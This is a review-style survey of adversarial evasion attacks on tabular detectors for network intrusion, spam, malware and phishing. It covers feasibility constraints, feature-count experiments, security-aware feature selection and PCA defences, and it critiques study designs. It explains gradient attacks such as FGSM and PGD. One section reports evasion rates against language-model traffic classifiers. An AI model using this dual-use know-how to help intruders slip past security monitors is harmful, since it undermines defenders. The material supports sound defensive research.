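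*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that use relations between features or control over them. One, by Simonetto and colleagues, adds yes-or-no features computed from pairs of existing ones. Normal inputs always have the right values for these, while an attack that ignores them will probably get some wrong. But a deployed system would compute the new features from the old ones, so they would be correct for any real input, including an attacker's. Changing an original feature would then change the features derived from it as a side effect, which might raise or lower the score.

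The other defence, by Debicha and colleagues, puts a detector of altered inputs in front of an intrusion detection system. The detector combines one model for features an attacker can change directly, one for features that depend on other features, and one for features an attacker can't change. This defence keeps all the features but treats them differently depending on how much an attacker can control them.

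### How many studies respect these limits

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that proposed new attacks on tabular models, which take a row of measurements as input. They recorded which practical limits each study built into its attack or its evaluation.

| What the study took into account | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of any kind | 44 |
| Valid types and ranges, such as whole numbers for counts | 38 |
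| Features that the attacker cannot change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three of these kinds of feasibility | 13 |
| Plausibility to a person | 11 |
| Preserved meaning | 6 |

Only about a quarter of the studies respected all three kinds of feasibility. The review left out attacks that change the object before feature extraction, so these counts describe only work in feature space. The low figure for preserved meaning partly reflects disagreement about whether preserving it matters. Kireev and colleagues argue that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker gets what they want from a feasible input, even if its true label has changed.

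Of the 28 studies that dealt with relations between features, 13 did so implicitly. Most of these used generative models, hoping that a model trained on real data would reproduce the patterns in that data. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that up to 99% of the samples from such models can be infeasible. That figure comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024), which measured ordinary synthetic data rather than attacks.

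They trained five generative models on six datasets with known rules, for instance that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading can't be below the lowest. On the medical data, between 78.2% and 99.9% of the generated samples broke at least one rule, depending on the model. The range was 3.0% to 11.1% on data about web addresses and 3.9% to 100% on loan data. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), which used a broader class of rules, found a similar spread for two such models on five datasets, from 8.5% to 100%.

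These rates depend heavily on how many rules a dataset has, because breaking one rule makes a sample infeasible. With 31 rules, the most in any of the six datasets, a model that satisfied each rule 90% of the time independently would still produce 96% infeasible samples. The rates are also weak evidence about attacks in general, because a generative model builds each sample from scratch, whereas most attacks start with a real input that satisfies every rule and change part of it. They do show that training on real data doesn't guarantee feasible samples, which weakens the case for relying on it in those 13 studies. Stoian and colleagues eliminated the violations by adding a final step that moves each value to the nearest one the rules allow.

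### Attacks that follow rules learned from data

The rules are often unknown, so Ben-Tov and colleagues use a database method to extract "denial constraints" from the training data. Each constraint lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. One such rule for flows would be that if a flow has at least as many packets as another and no more bytes, its mean packet size can't be larger. The method can find this rule without being given the formula for the mean. It tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of the data, so a few malformed records don't stop it from finding a useful rule.

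Their attack first changes a few features by small amounts to find a vector that fools the classifier. A solver then adjusts up to half of the features until the vector satisfies the rules, and the attack succeeds if the result still fools the classifier. They found that limiting the initial change already reduced the number of broken rules, probably because the vector stayed close to a real record.

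Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier used a different method of learning rules. Their attacks produced feasible, misclassified inputs at most 60.0% of the time, and they concluded that relations between features make models more robust. Attacks by Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under the same kind of rule, so at least part of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

This is evidence against assuming that dependence between features will stop an attacker, but the tests used few features. The three datasets, on phishing pages, bank customers and personal incomes, had between 10 and 13 each. The phishing data originally had 48, and the experimenters kept the 10 that gave the best accuracy. With more features, an attacker would have more relations to satisfy, which might make the attack harder.

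Even a vector that satisfies the learned rules may not correspond to a real object. One impossible vector in the paper describes a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. The learned rules may miss contradictions like this, or forbid combinations that are possible but rare. In a test with phishing pages, though, vectors from the new attack were easier to turn into real pages than those from earlier techniques.

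### What the sender of a flow controls

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of five intrusion datasets by how much control the traffic's sender has over them. For example, the sender directly controls the number of packets they send. They can influence connection rates only indirectly, by behaving differently over many flows, and they have no control over the number of bytes the other machine returns.

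| Dataset | Features | Direct control | Indirect control | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |

RT-IoT2022 has twice as many features as NSL-KDD, but only seven more that the sender directly controls. The number of directly controlled features is an upper limit on how many the sender can change independently, because some of them depend on one another.

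Li then simulated an attacker who could change only the directly controlled features, with a budget of between 1% and 50% of each feature's range. The attacker trained a surrogate model of boosted decision trees on the same data as the targets, and never queried the targets. The targets were another set of boosted trees, a small neural network, and seven fairly small open-weight language models that classified each flow from a short written description. The next table shows the success rate of the gradient-based attack, averaged over the budgets. The language-model column averages only the models that classified unaltered traffic reasonably well.

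| Dataset | Directly controlled features | Language models | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

The number of directly controlled features does not predict the attack's success. All three kinds of classifier were easiest to fool on CIC-IDS-2018, where the attacker directly controlled the fewest features. The boosted trees were about six times as vulnerable on HIKARI-2021 as on RT-IoT2022, although the attacker controlled nearly the same number of features. The datasets differ in their traffic and in how closely the surrogate matched the target, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the features. Li attributes the attack's low success rates against the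 neural network mainly to poor transfer from a tree-based surrogate.

These rates count every flow that the attack caused a classifier to mislabel, including normal traffic. When Li counted only attack traffic, the average for the language models was higher on every dataset, ranging from 39% on NSL-KDD to 78% on CIC-IDS-2018. Some of those attacks may still have raised an alarm, because the classifier could mistake one kind of attack for another. The language models were also unstable under random changes. When one of them was tested on RT-IoT2022, random changes succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the targeted attack on the same features.

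The altered vectors also may not correspond to real flows. The attack held all the other features fixed, but sending more bytes in a real flow would also change rates and averages, and these side effects could have helped or hurt the attacker. The attack also didn't account for relations among the directly controlled features, and it included no check that the traffic would still do harm.

The attack did not keep whole-number features whole, so it could produce fractions of a packet. In a test on NSL-KDD, Li measured the effect of this missing constraint by rounding the 17 features that have to be whole numbers. Rounding made no measurable difference to the success rate when the attacker could change each feature by 1% of its range. It lowered the rate by 3.6% when the limit was 5%, and by 22% to 26% when the limit was 15% or more.

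## Experiments that vary the number of features in intrusion detectors

Public datasets for intrusion detection have been adding features. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, describes each flow with forty-odd features, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with eighty-odd, and a 2025 revision of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with more than 300. elShehaby and Matrawy give these figures and ask whether detectors need so many. Because the traffic also differs between datasets, they trained detectors on larger and smaller sets of features from the same data. They conclude that about 30 features are enough and that the rest make a detector easier to evade. This is the most direct recent test of the question, but its design doesn't rule out other explanations for the results.

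### Six feature sets and three attacks

elShehaby and Matrawy used a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in which other researchers had fixed wrong labels and badly computed features. They ranked the 123 features with a test that compares how much a feature differs between classes with how much it varies within them, then kept the top 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or all 123. They trained neural networks on each set, with one to five hidden layers and three activation functions (the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum), and varied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Counting the different attacks and budgets, they tested about 2,200 configurations.

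The simulated attacker knows the network completely and uses one of three gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

If the slopes of the loss L with respect to three features are 0.8, −0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.2, FGSM raises the first feature by 0.2, lowers the second by 0.2 and leaves the third unchanged. The other two attacks repeat smaller steps like this and keep the total change within the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point nearby, which helps it avoid getting stuck at poor local maxima of the loss.

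All three attacks have an L-infinity budget. Since the numerical features have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker move each of them by up to half a standard deviation.

### Twelve features were too few

The 12-feature detectors missed 4% to 5% of intrusions, while detectors with 30 or more features missed less than 0.2%. The 12-feature detectors also had slightly lower F1 scores on unaltered traffic than the rest.

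At ε = 0.1 and 0.3, the attacks succeeded more often against some networks with 12 features, the smallest set, than against the same networks with 30. Beyond 30 features, the success rate rose steeply as more were added.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the first part by saying that, with only 12 heavily weighted features, any change disturbs something important. But the 30-feature set contains the same 12, and the attack can move them just as far. What must have changed is how much the detector relied on them. By the linear formula for L-infinity cost, the starting score would have to grow faster than the total size of the weights. That is the redundancy argument for more features, and it seems to hold here up to about 30, even under the measure least favourable to it.

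They suggest that the rise after 30 features occurs because a wider input lets the attacker spread small changes over dozens of less important features. But an L-infinity budget gives the attacker no reason to spread changes, because it allows a change of up to ε in every feature, however many there are. Going from 30 features to 123 therefore about quadruples the sum of the permitted changes and doubles their Euclidean length. Some of the rise may come from this larger total budget, and that part would apply to real intruders only if they could also make four times as much change in total.

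The experiment also added features in order from most to least important. The last 93 barely improved accuracy on unaltered traffic, so the experiment compares a few strong features with the same features plus many weak ones. Adding 93 strong features might have had a different effect.

The dataset had only eighty-odd columns before encoding, so perhaps a third or more of the 123 are yes-or-no columns that each stand for one value of a categorical feature. The paper doesn't say how the attacks treated these columns. If the attacks changed them like any other number, a flow whose protocol columns were (1, 0, 0) could end up with (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which no real flow can have. In one dataset in *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, encoding turns eight categorical features into 99 columns and raises the total from 14 to 105. An attack that treats those columns as continuous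 can change 99 separate values, while a real attacker can only choose a category for each of the eight features.

The success rate is also hard to interpret because it counts any altered flow whose label changes from correct to incorrect. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 6% of the test flows were intrusions. If the experimenters altered every test flow, the rate mostly measures how easily normal traffic can be turned into a false alarm, which does not help an intruder.

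### Depth, activation and gradient masking

Attack success rose with the number of hidden layers for all three attacks. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that the performance of deeper detectors falls faster under FGSM as ε increases. Dropout made little difference.

The choice of activation function mattered more. Networks with ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, were much harder to fool than networks with the smoother functions Tanh and ELU. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking. A neuron that outputs a constant zero has a slope of zero, so it gives no information to an attacker following the gradient.

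Gradient masking is a weak basis for a defence because it hides the route across the boundary without moving the boundary further away, and an attacker who doesn't need the gradient may still find it. Biggio and colleagues saw something similar in 2013, when neural networks seemed robust until a change to the search carried it past the flat regions. elShehaby and Matrawy tried no gradient-free attack, although they argue that real intruders would use simple, blind changes. They also say that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should do even better against a weaker one, but that doesn't follow if the defence works by making the gradient misleading. The masking is probably only partial, since the iterative attacks generally beat the single-step one, as they should when gradients are informative.

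As a side result, the paper reports that attacks on the deepest networks had a high success rate but only slightly lowered the probability those networks gave the correct class. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an attack that changes a confident, correct answer has to take most of the probability away from that class. Perhaps the experimenters measured confidence in whichever class the network chose.

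Their final comparison is between an undefended ReLU network with one hidden layer and 30 features, and adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers and all 123 features. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network, more than 50% and 60% of the time against the deep ReLU networks, and nearly every time against deep networks with Tanh or ELU.

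The networks being compared differ in depth, feature count and training, so the comparison can't show that dropping features is better than adversarial training. Separating these effects would require a shallow network adversarially trained on all 123 features and another on 30. The near-total failure of the deep Tanh and ELU networks also suggests that their adversarial training wasn't very effective at that budget.

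The small network is still attractive in practice because it trained in about 8 seconds, against 37 for the deepest network on all the features, and had an F1 score of 0.995. But a good score on held-out flows from the same computer network is weak evidence about which features a detector can do without. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, trained boosted trees on UNSW-NB15 with 36, 32 and 29 features and got F1 scores of 0.997 each time. When they tested the same detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the scores were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.81. The UNSW-NB15 scores showed neither the slight drop at 32 features nor the large gain at 29. They tested evasion only with the 29-feature set, so their results don't show whether detectors with more features would have been easier to evade.

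### One constant added to every feature

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared four ways of reducing a set of more than 260 features. The samples are labelled with 16 classes and, judging by the paper cited as their source, are malware files rather than network flows. Three of the methods select features. The first, permutation importance, shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. The other two are recursive elimination, a form of backward elimination, and mutual information, also called information gain. The fourth method, principal component analysis (PCA), replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums that preserve most of their variation.

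They measured the benefit with a "mitigation score":

mitigation score = (clean − attacked, with all features) − (clean − attacked, after reduction)

"Clean" and "attacked" stand for accuracy, or for F1 averaged over the classes, without and with the attack. A positive score means that the attack lowers the metric less after reduction, which can happen even if the classifier is no better under attack. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% with all features, and from 80% to 60% after reduction, the mitigation score is +15 points, although the reduced classifier is equally accurate under attack and much less accurate without it. Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures only relative robustness.

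Most of their attacks tamper with the training data. One alters test inputs and so counts as evasion, although they list evasion as future work. It tests 1,000 evenly spaced numbers between −ε and ε, picks the one that does the most damage on average to a group of classifiers, and adds it to every feature of every test input. The table shows how reduction affected accuracy under this attack, with ε set to 0.25 and 0.5. "Mixed" means that reduction increased the damage at 0.25 and lessened it at 0.5.

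| Classifier | PCA | Permutation importance | Recursive elimination | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | helped | helped | helped | helped |
| Decision tree | helped | helped | hurt | helped |
| Random forest | hurt | mixed | hurt in most tests | mixed |
| Neural network | helped | helped | helped | helped |
| Nearest neighbours | hurt badly | mixed | hurt at 0.25 | helped |

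The F1 results were less favourable, with PCA and recursive elimination making the damage worse in most of the evasion tests. Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that the effect of feature reduction depends on the combination of classifier, attack and reduction method.

Such an attack is a poor test of whether features give an attacker ways to change the score, because a single constant can't move each feature in the direction that helps the attacker most. The five-word spam filter has weights of 2.0, 1.5, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.7, which add up to 1.0, so subtracting 0.5 from every feature lowers the score by only 0.5. An attacker who changed each feature by 0.5 but chose the direction separately could lower it by 3.0.

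Removing features can have opposite effects on the two attacks. If the designer dropped the three benign words and the other weights stayed the same, the constant attack would lower the score by 1.75 instead of 0.5, while the better attack would lower it by 1.75 instead of 3.0. The restricted filter would therefore look weaker under the constant attack and stronger under the better one. Some of the entries in the table may similarly depend on which signs the weights happen to have.

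A universal perturbation is one change that the attacker applies to many inputs, and it can have a different value for each feature. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, look for a single vector of this kind that works on all malware. They also limit which features can change, leaving 17 of the 2,381 in one malware dataset. Adding a constant to more than 260 features assumes that the attacker has far more control. Meymani and Razavi-Far also don't report how many features each method kept, so their results can't show how robustness varies with the number of features.

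### Similar numbers, different features

In 2021, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues reported in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* that robustness fell as the number of features rose. They trained a neural network to separate normal traffic from denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017, an older dataset of network flows. The model labelled unaltered flows perfectly, but the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) cut its accuracy to about 59%.

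The experiments first added features in the order the dataset lists them. Successful attacks tended to need smaller changes as features were added, with exceptions. Adding one timing feature that strongly indicates a denial-of-service attack made the required change larger.

Adding the features in order of importance instead produced a sawtooth pattern in the required change, which jumped when certain features were added and then declined gradually. The change peaked at about 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the original order. Both orders cover the same numbers of features, so the difference must come from which features were in the set.

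McCarthy and colleagues then removed features one by one, each time dropping the feature that FGSM had changed most and retraining. Accuracy under attack rose from 59% to 79%, with no loss on unaltered flows. Cutting to about 50 features cancelled the attack at ε = 0.05, and cutting to about 20 cancelled it at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.15, even cutting to 20 didn't fully cancel it. Removing features did help against this attack, but the method removes features that the attack can move a long way, so the result is little evidence about removing features in general. Plain FGSM also moves every feature with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so the differences between features may reflect how much room each had to move before reaching the edge of its range more than how much influence it had.

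*Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares two feature sets of nearly equal size from CICIDS2017 by training four types of tree-based detector on each. One set has 24 features, all about the timing and rate of packets. The other has 26, chosen by combining five selection methods. Nineteen of those also measure timing, and the rest include the destination port, header size and payload size.

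The attack doesn't use gradients. It learns which ranges and combinations of values occur in each class, then changes the flow within those limits until the detector classifies it as normal or 15 rounds have passed. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Detector | 24 timing features, no attack | 24 timing features, attacked | 26 selected features, no attack | 26 selected features, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
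| Random forest | 89.7 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 61.5 |
| XGBoost | 89.8 | 0.06 | 97.6 | 14.7 |
| LightGBM | 89.1 | 0.09 | 97.5 | 48.7 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 89.1 | 0.01 | 97.2 | 21.4 |

Two extra features can't account for that gap. The selected set also did better before the attack, so its advantage might come partly from a higher starting score. In a corrected version of the data, both sets gave F1 scores above 99% on unaltered flows. Under attack, the timing features scored at most 0.2% and the selected ones between 1% and 23%, a smaller gap than in the original data but in the same direction.

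Adversarial training made the choice of features much less important. After this training, the attacked detectors scored 74% to 86% on the original data with the timing features and about 97% with the selected ones. On the corrected data, the random forest did slightly worse with the selected features. The choice of features may therefore matter less than tests of only undefended detectors suggest.

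### Results that favour more information

*NetGuise* (2026) reshapes network traffic so that a censor's classifier can't recognise it from the first packets of a connection. Its evaluation tested two countermeasures related to the number of features. One was to restrict the classifier to features that the reshaping affects less. This reduced evasion, but the classifier's macro-averaged F1 score on unaltered traffic fell from 97.2% to 62.1% when it used only the direction and spacing of packets, and to 41.5% when it used only their direction.

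The other countermeasure was to watch each connection for longer. This also reduced evasion substantially while keeping performance high, because the later packets gave the classifier information that the attacker hadn't disguised. But the censor has to wait longer before deciding.

A small feature set can also be the worst choice. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) compared feature sets for detecting phishing pages and found that the one with only surface features was the least robust. Half of the successful evasions of that set took one unit of effort or less. With every set, evasion concentrated on a few influential features that were easy to change. Where a restricted set did better, it was because some pages could no longer feasibly be changed to evade detection, while the others remained easy to disguise.

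In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), reducing images of handwritten digits and clothing to their principal components also lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, both on normal images and under PGD attack. The experimenters had widened the networks to keep their capacity constant, so a smaller network can't explain the loss. Images differ from network flows, but the result agrees with PCA's poor performance in some of Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests.

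In an experiment on Android malware, Herzog and colleagues varied how many numbers a text encoder uses to describe each string in an app. They used the version of their detector without the monotonic guarantee. With an encoder from OpenAI, going from 128 numbers to 3,072 raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 88.5% to 96.5%. With a simple method based on short runs of characters, the same increase lowered it from 99.8% to 95.4%. These numbers aren't features that an attacker can set one at a time, and some of the differences are within the variation between training runs. The two encoders also gave opposite results, so it is hard to draw a general rule about dimension from them.

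### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the number of features, an experimenter has to keep the kinds of features from changing with it, which random subsets do on average. From the 123 features, one could draw 50 random sets of 30 and 50 random sets of 60, train a detector on each, and attack them all. If the attack succeeds more often on the larger sets on average, the number of features matters for that attack. If its success rate varies more among the sets of 30 than it differs between the two sizes, the choice of features matters more. The yes-or-no columns of one category should be included or left out together, since they record a single choice.

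Random subsets of 60 features still contain more information than subsets of 30. Duplicating features would increase their number without adding information. Suppose an experimenter uses ten copies of each of the top 12 features, for 120 in total. A linear classifier with a suitably rescaled L2 penalty would give each copy a tenth of the original weight. The smallest change that evades the classifier would then stay the same size in the L-infinity norm, but grow by a factor of about 3.2 in the L2 norm and tenfold in the L1 norm. If a neural network with these 120 inputs were easier to fool at the same ε than one with the original 12, the cause would be how training handles extra inputs, as the experiments with copied pixels suggest for images.

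In real traffic, ten copies of a measurement always have the same value, so the experimenter should attack the detector twice, once letting the attack change each copy separately and once requiring the copies to stay equal. Any attack that succeeds only when the copies can differ relies on feature vectors that no flow can produce.

Researchers need to set the attacker's budget with the same care. The table starts from an attacker who may change each of 30 features by 0.3, and shows the allowance per feature that would keep the total the same as the number of features changes.

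| Features | Usual test: same ε for each | ε that keeps the L2 total fixed | ε that keeps the L1 total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 123 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

These allowances assume that the attacker uses the full ε on every feature, as FGSM does. In a stronger attack, the attacker could divide the total budget among the features unevenly. With a fixed L1 total of 9, for example, the attacker might use it all on the few features with the steepest slopes. None of these budgets is right for every intruder, so a good experiment would report results for several. Better still, it could record the smallest successful change to each flow under each measure, so that readers could apply whichever limit they find realistic.

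Finally, every detector should be tested on the same malicious flows, chosen from those that all of them catch before the attack. Otherwise, a 12-feature detector that already misses 5% of intrusions is tested on different flows, probably easier to detect, than one that misses almost none. Several attacks should be tried on each flow, including one without gradients and one built on a surrogate model, and the most successful should count. A feature set would then not seem more robust just because it makes the gradient harder to follow.

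## Selecting features with the attacker in mind

A designer who has to drop features can choose which ones to keep for security as well as accuracy, by simulating attacks during selection and favouring features that make evasion harder.

### Accuracy plus the cost of evasion

Zhang and colleagues choose the subset θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ), where θ contains exactly m features

G is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the subset, S is the average effort needed to make a malicious sample evade it, and λ is the weight given to security. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary wrapper feature selection.

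Like other wrappers, the method builds the subset greedily:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, and train a classifier on each of the resulting sets.
3. Measure each classifier's accuracy on held-out data, then attack it and record the smallest change that gets each malicious sample past it. The average of these changes is S.
4. Divide every S by the largest S found in this round, and calculate G + λS.
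5. Keep the feature with the highest total, and repeat from step 2 until the set has m features.

The backward version removes, in each round, the feature whose loss leaves the highest total.

Suppose a spam filter already uses some words and three candidates remain, with λ = 0.5:

| Word added | Accuracy, G | Average words to change, S | S divided by the largest S | G + 0.5 × rescaled S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
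| winner | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| free | 0.94 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| regards | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

This wrapper adds "free", whereas an ordinary one would add "winner". Choosing "free" lowers accuracy by one percentage point and makes the spammer change one more word on average. A λ of 0.5 puts a lot of weight on security, since an S 2% below the largest lowers a candidate's score as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy.

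Totals from different rounds aren't comparable because of the rescaling in step 4. In every round the most secure candidate gets the same security score, λ, whether evading it takes 2 words or 20. The method can therefore pick a good set of 100 words, but the designer can't use its totals to judge whether 100 words are better than 400.

Simulating the attacks is slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 involves about 45,000 candidate sets, and splitting the data five ways to measure accuracy means training about 225,000 classifiers. An ordinary wrapper also trains these classifiers, but this one must attack them as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that a designer usually selects features before deployment, when speed matters less. Weight evenness is quicker to compute, but it did not track how hard the classifier was to evade, so it could not replace the simulation.

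### Spam and PDF files

Zhang and colleagues tested the forward version on the TREC 2007 emails with a linear support vector machine, starting from 500 words. Each of the five runs used 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, on the condition that the filter lose no more than 1% of its detections when nobody attacks it.

They compared the result with an ordinary forward wrapper at sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. They measured the share of spam detected when the filter blocked 1% of legitimate email. The attacker could change up to 20 words per message, and either knew the filter exactly or trained a surrogate on 500 emails. In both cases the attacker knew which words the filter used.

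Without an attack, the two methods performed about equally well. The ordinary wrapper was occasionally slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Under attack, the security-aware method was significantly better at every size and for both kinds of attacker. A spammer could still evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words, even with only a surrogate to work from.

The second experiment used a support vector machine with a curved boundary and counts of 114 keywords from about 11,600 PDF files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any. Zhang and colleagues used the backward version, with λ at 0.9, to keep 23, 46, 68 or 91 keywords. They repeated the test ten times with 500 files for training and 500 for testing.

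The security-aware method again detected more malware under attack on average, with no significant loss of accuracy when there was no attack. But the results varied much more between runs, possibly because the training sets were smaller and the boundary was curved. Few differences were statistically significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge. When the attacker had a surrogate and could add more than three keywords, the differences were significant for feature sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, but not consistently for 91. So the evidence from PDFs is weaker, especially for the strongest attacker.

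The method mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files, although it was not explicitly designed to. This is because the attacker can add keywords but can't remove them. The attacker can make a malicious file look more legitimate by adding keywords that legitimate files often contain, but can't remove the keywords that make it look malicious. The selection therefore approximates the rule behind monotonic classifiers, but without their guarantee, because a curved boundary can let the score fall even when the attacker adds more of a suspicious keyword.

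Zhang and colleagues suggest a shortcut based on this, though they did not test it. If attackers can only raise feature values, a designer could favour features with low values in legitimate samples, without training or attacking a classifier.

### Better subsets, not fewer features

These comparisons are all between subsets of the same size. They show that 100 words chosen with the attacker in mind are harder to evade than 100 words chosen for accuracy alone, but not that either set is harder to evade than all 500 words. The studies that led Zhang and colleagues to the problem suggested that ordinary selection makes evasion easier, so the method may only recover part of the robustness that ordinary selection loses.

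The method also chose only from 500 words preselected by information gain, which does not take security into account. Some of the discarded words may have been weak predictors but useful as extra evidence that a spammer would have to remove.

Another limitation is that S is an average, which can hide pages that are easy to disguise. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, almost every lowest-cost evasion of a restricted feature set called RA-8 began with the same feature, the state of the page's security certificate. When that feature started at one of its two lower values, attackers could still disguise the page at a median cost between 1 and 2, no higher than the median of 2 for the full set. A designer concerned about such pages could replace the average in the objective with, say, the cost of the least costly tenth of evasions.

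### Filters that skip the simulated attack

Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, avoid the expensive simulation by adapting a filter method called mRMR, short for "minimum redundancy and maximum relevance". Ordinary mRMR adds features one at a time. If K is the set already chosen, the next feature is the one with the highest value of

I(xᵢ; y) − (1/|K|) × (sum of I(xᵢ; xⱼ) over the features j in K)

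I is mutual information, the same quantity as information gain. The first term measures how much information the feature gives about the label y, and the second measures its average overlap with the features already in the set.

Suppose the filter already has "money". The word "cash" carries 0.30 bits of information about the label but shares 0.25 bits with "money", so it scores 0.05. The word "prize" carries 0.10 bits but shares nothing with "money", so it scores 0.10 and is selected.

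The overlap penalty is awkward for a designer worried about evasion, because it discards the words that would have caught a spammer who swaps "money" for "cash". Wu and Li therefore add a term for robustness under attack. According to *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021), this term measures the distance between a malicious sample and its nearest legitimate neighbours.

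This distance is quick to compute because it requires no classifier, but it is only a rough guide to how many changes an attacker needs to make. An attacker who copies a legitimate email exactly will get past any filter that labels that email correctly, so the distance to such an email is an upper limit on the number of changes needed. The attacker may need far fewer. The email with "winner" and "free" got past the five-word filter after two changes, and would have done so even if the nearest legitimate email had differed from it by ten words.

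Wu and Li compared their method with plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and the wrapper of Zhang and colleagues, on spam and PDF files. They report that their method performed better under attack, needed less computation and had comparable accuracy. The attacker had perfect knowledge, so the result does not depend on keeping the selected features secret.

Embedded methods can also take perturbations into account. Lasso, as Bao and colleagues used it, selects features for accuracy alone. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds worst-case changes to the inputs during training, but to keep the selection stable on noisy data rather than to resist attackers.

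### Keeping directions instead of features

Principal component analysis also restricts what a classifier uses, by keeping only the k directions in which the data vary most. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed this as a defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*.

Their reasoning starts from the weights of a linear classifier. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the classifier needs a large weight to use it, and an attacker can then change the score a lot with a small change in that direction. Suppose a typical malicious input lies 10 units towards the malicious side in one direction and 0.1 units in another, and each direction adds 1 to the score. The weights must then be 0.1 and 10. With both directions, the attacker has to move the input an L2 distance of 2 / √(0.1² + 10²), or about 0.2, to evade detection. Without the second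 direction, the score drops from 2 to 1, but the distance rises to 1 / 0.1 = 10, which is about fifty times as far.

Real data gave smaller gains. Bhagoji and colleagues used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and sets of 561 measurements from a phone's motion sensors. From the phone measurements, the classifier had to tell whether the owner was walking, sitting and so on. In the table, the attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely. The last column shows how much larger the L2 change had to be to fool the classifier on 60% of the inputs.

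| Data and classifier | Components kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Increase in the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 80 of 784 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 6 times |
| Digits, small neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.7 times |
| Phone motion, linear | 70 of 561 | 96.7% | 94.4% | 1.5 times |

The defence looked much more effective against an attacker who didn't know about it. With an L2 budget of 0.5, attacks on the undefended linear digit classifier succeeded 99% of the time. When the designer kept 80 components, an attacker who targeted the original classifier succeeded 2% of the time, while one who knew about the change succeeded about 20% of the time.

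*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the digit experiment with 26 neural networks, which used between 9 and 784 components, and gave the attacker full knowledge. The hardest network to fool used 25 components, and attacks on it needed changes nearly three times as large as attacks on the network with all 784. This supports the original finding. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate, at 99.5%, and harder to fool.

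The experimenters then tested whether the components could also help a convolutional network. Because such a network needs an image as input, they reduced each image to its main components and converted the result back into an image. The network trained on these images was no more robust than one trained on the originals. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal benefit for a convolutional network. The choice of network mattered more than the number of components, and the reduction helped only the type of network that was worse to begin with.

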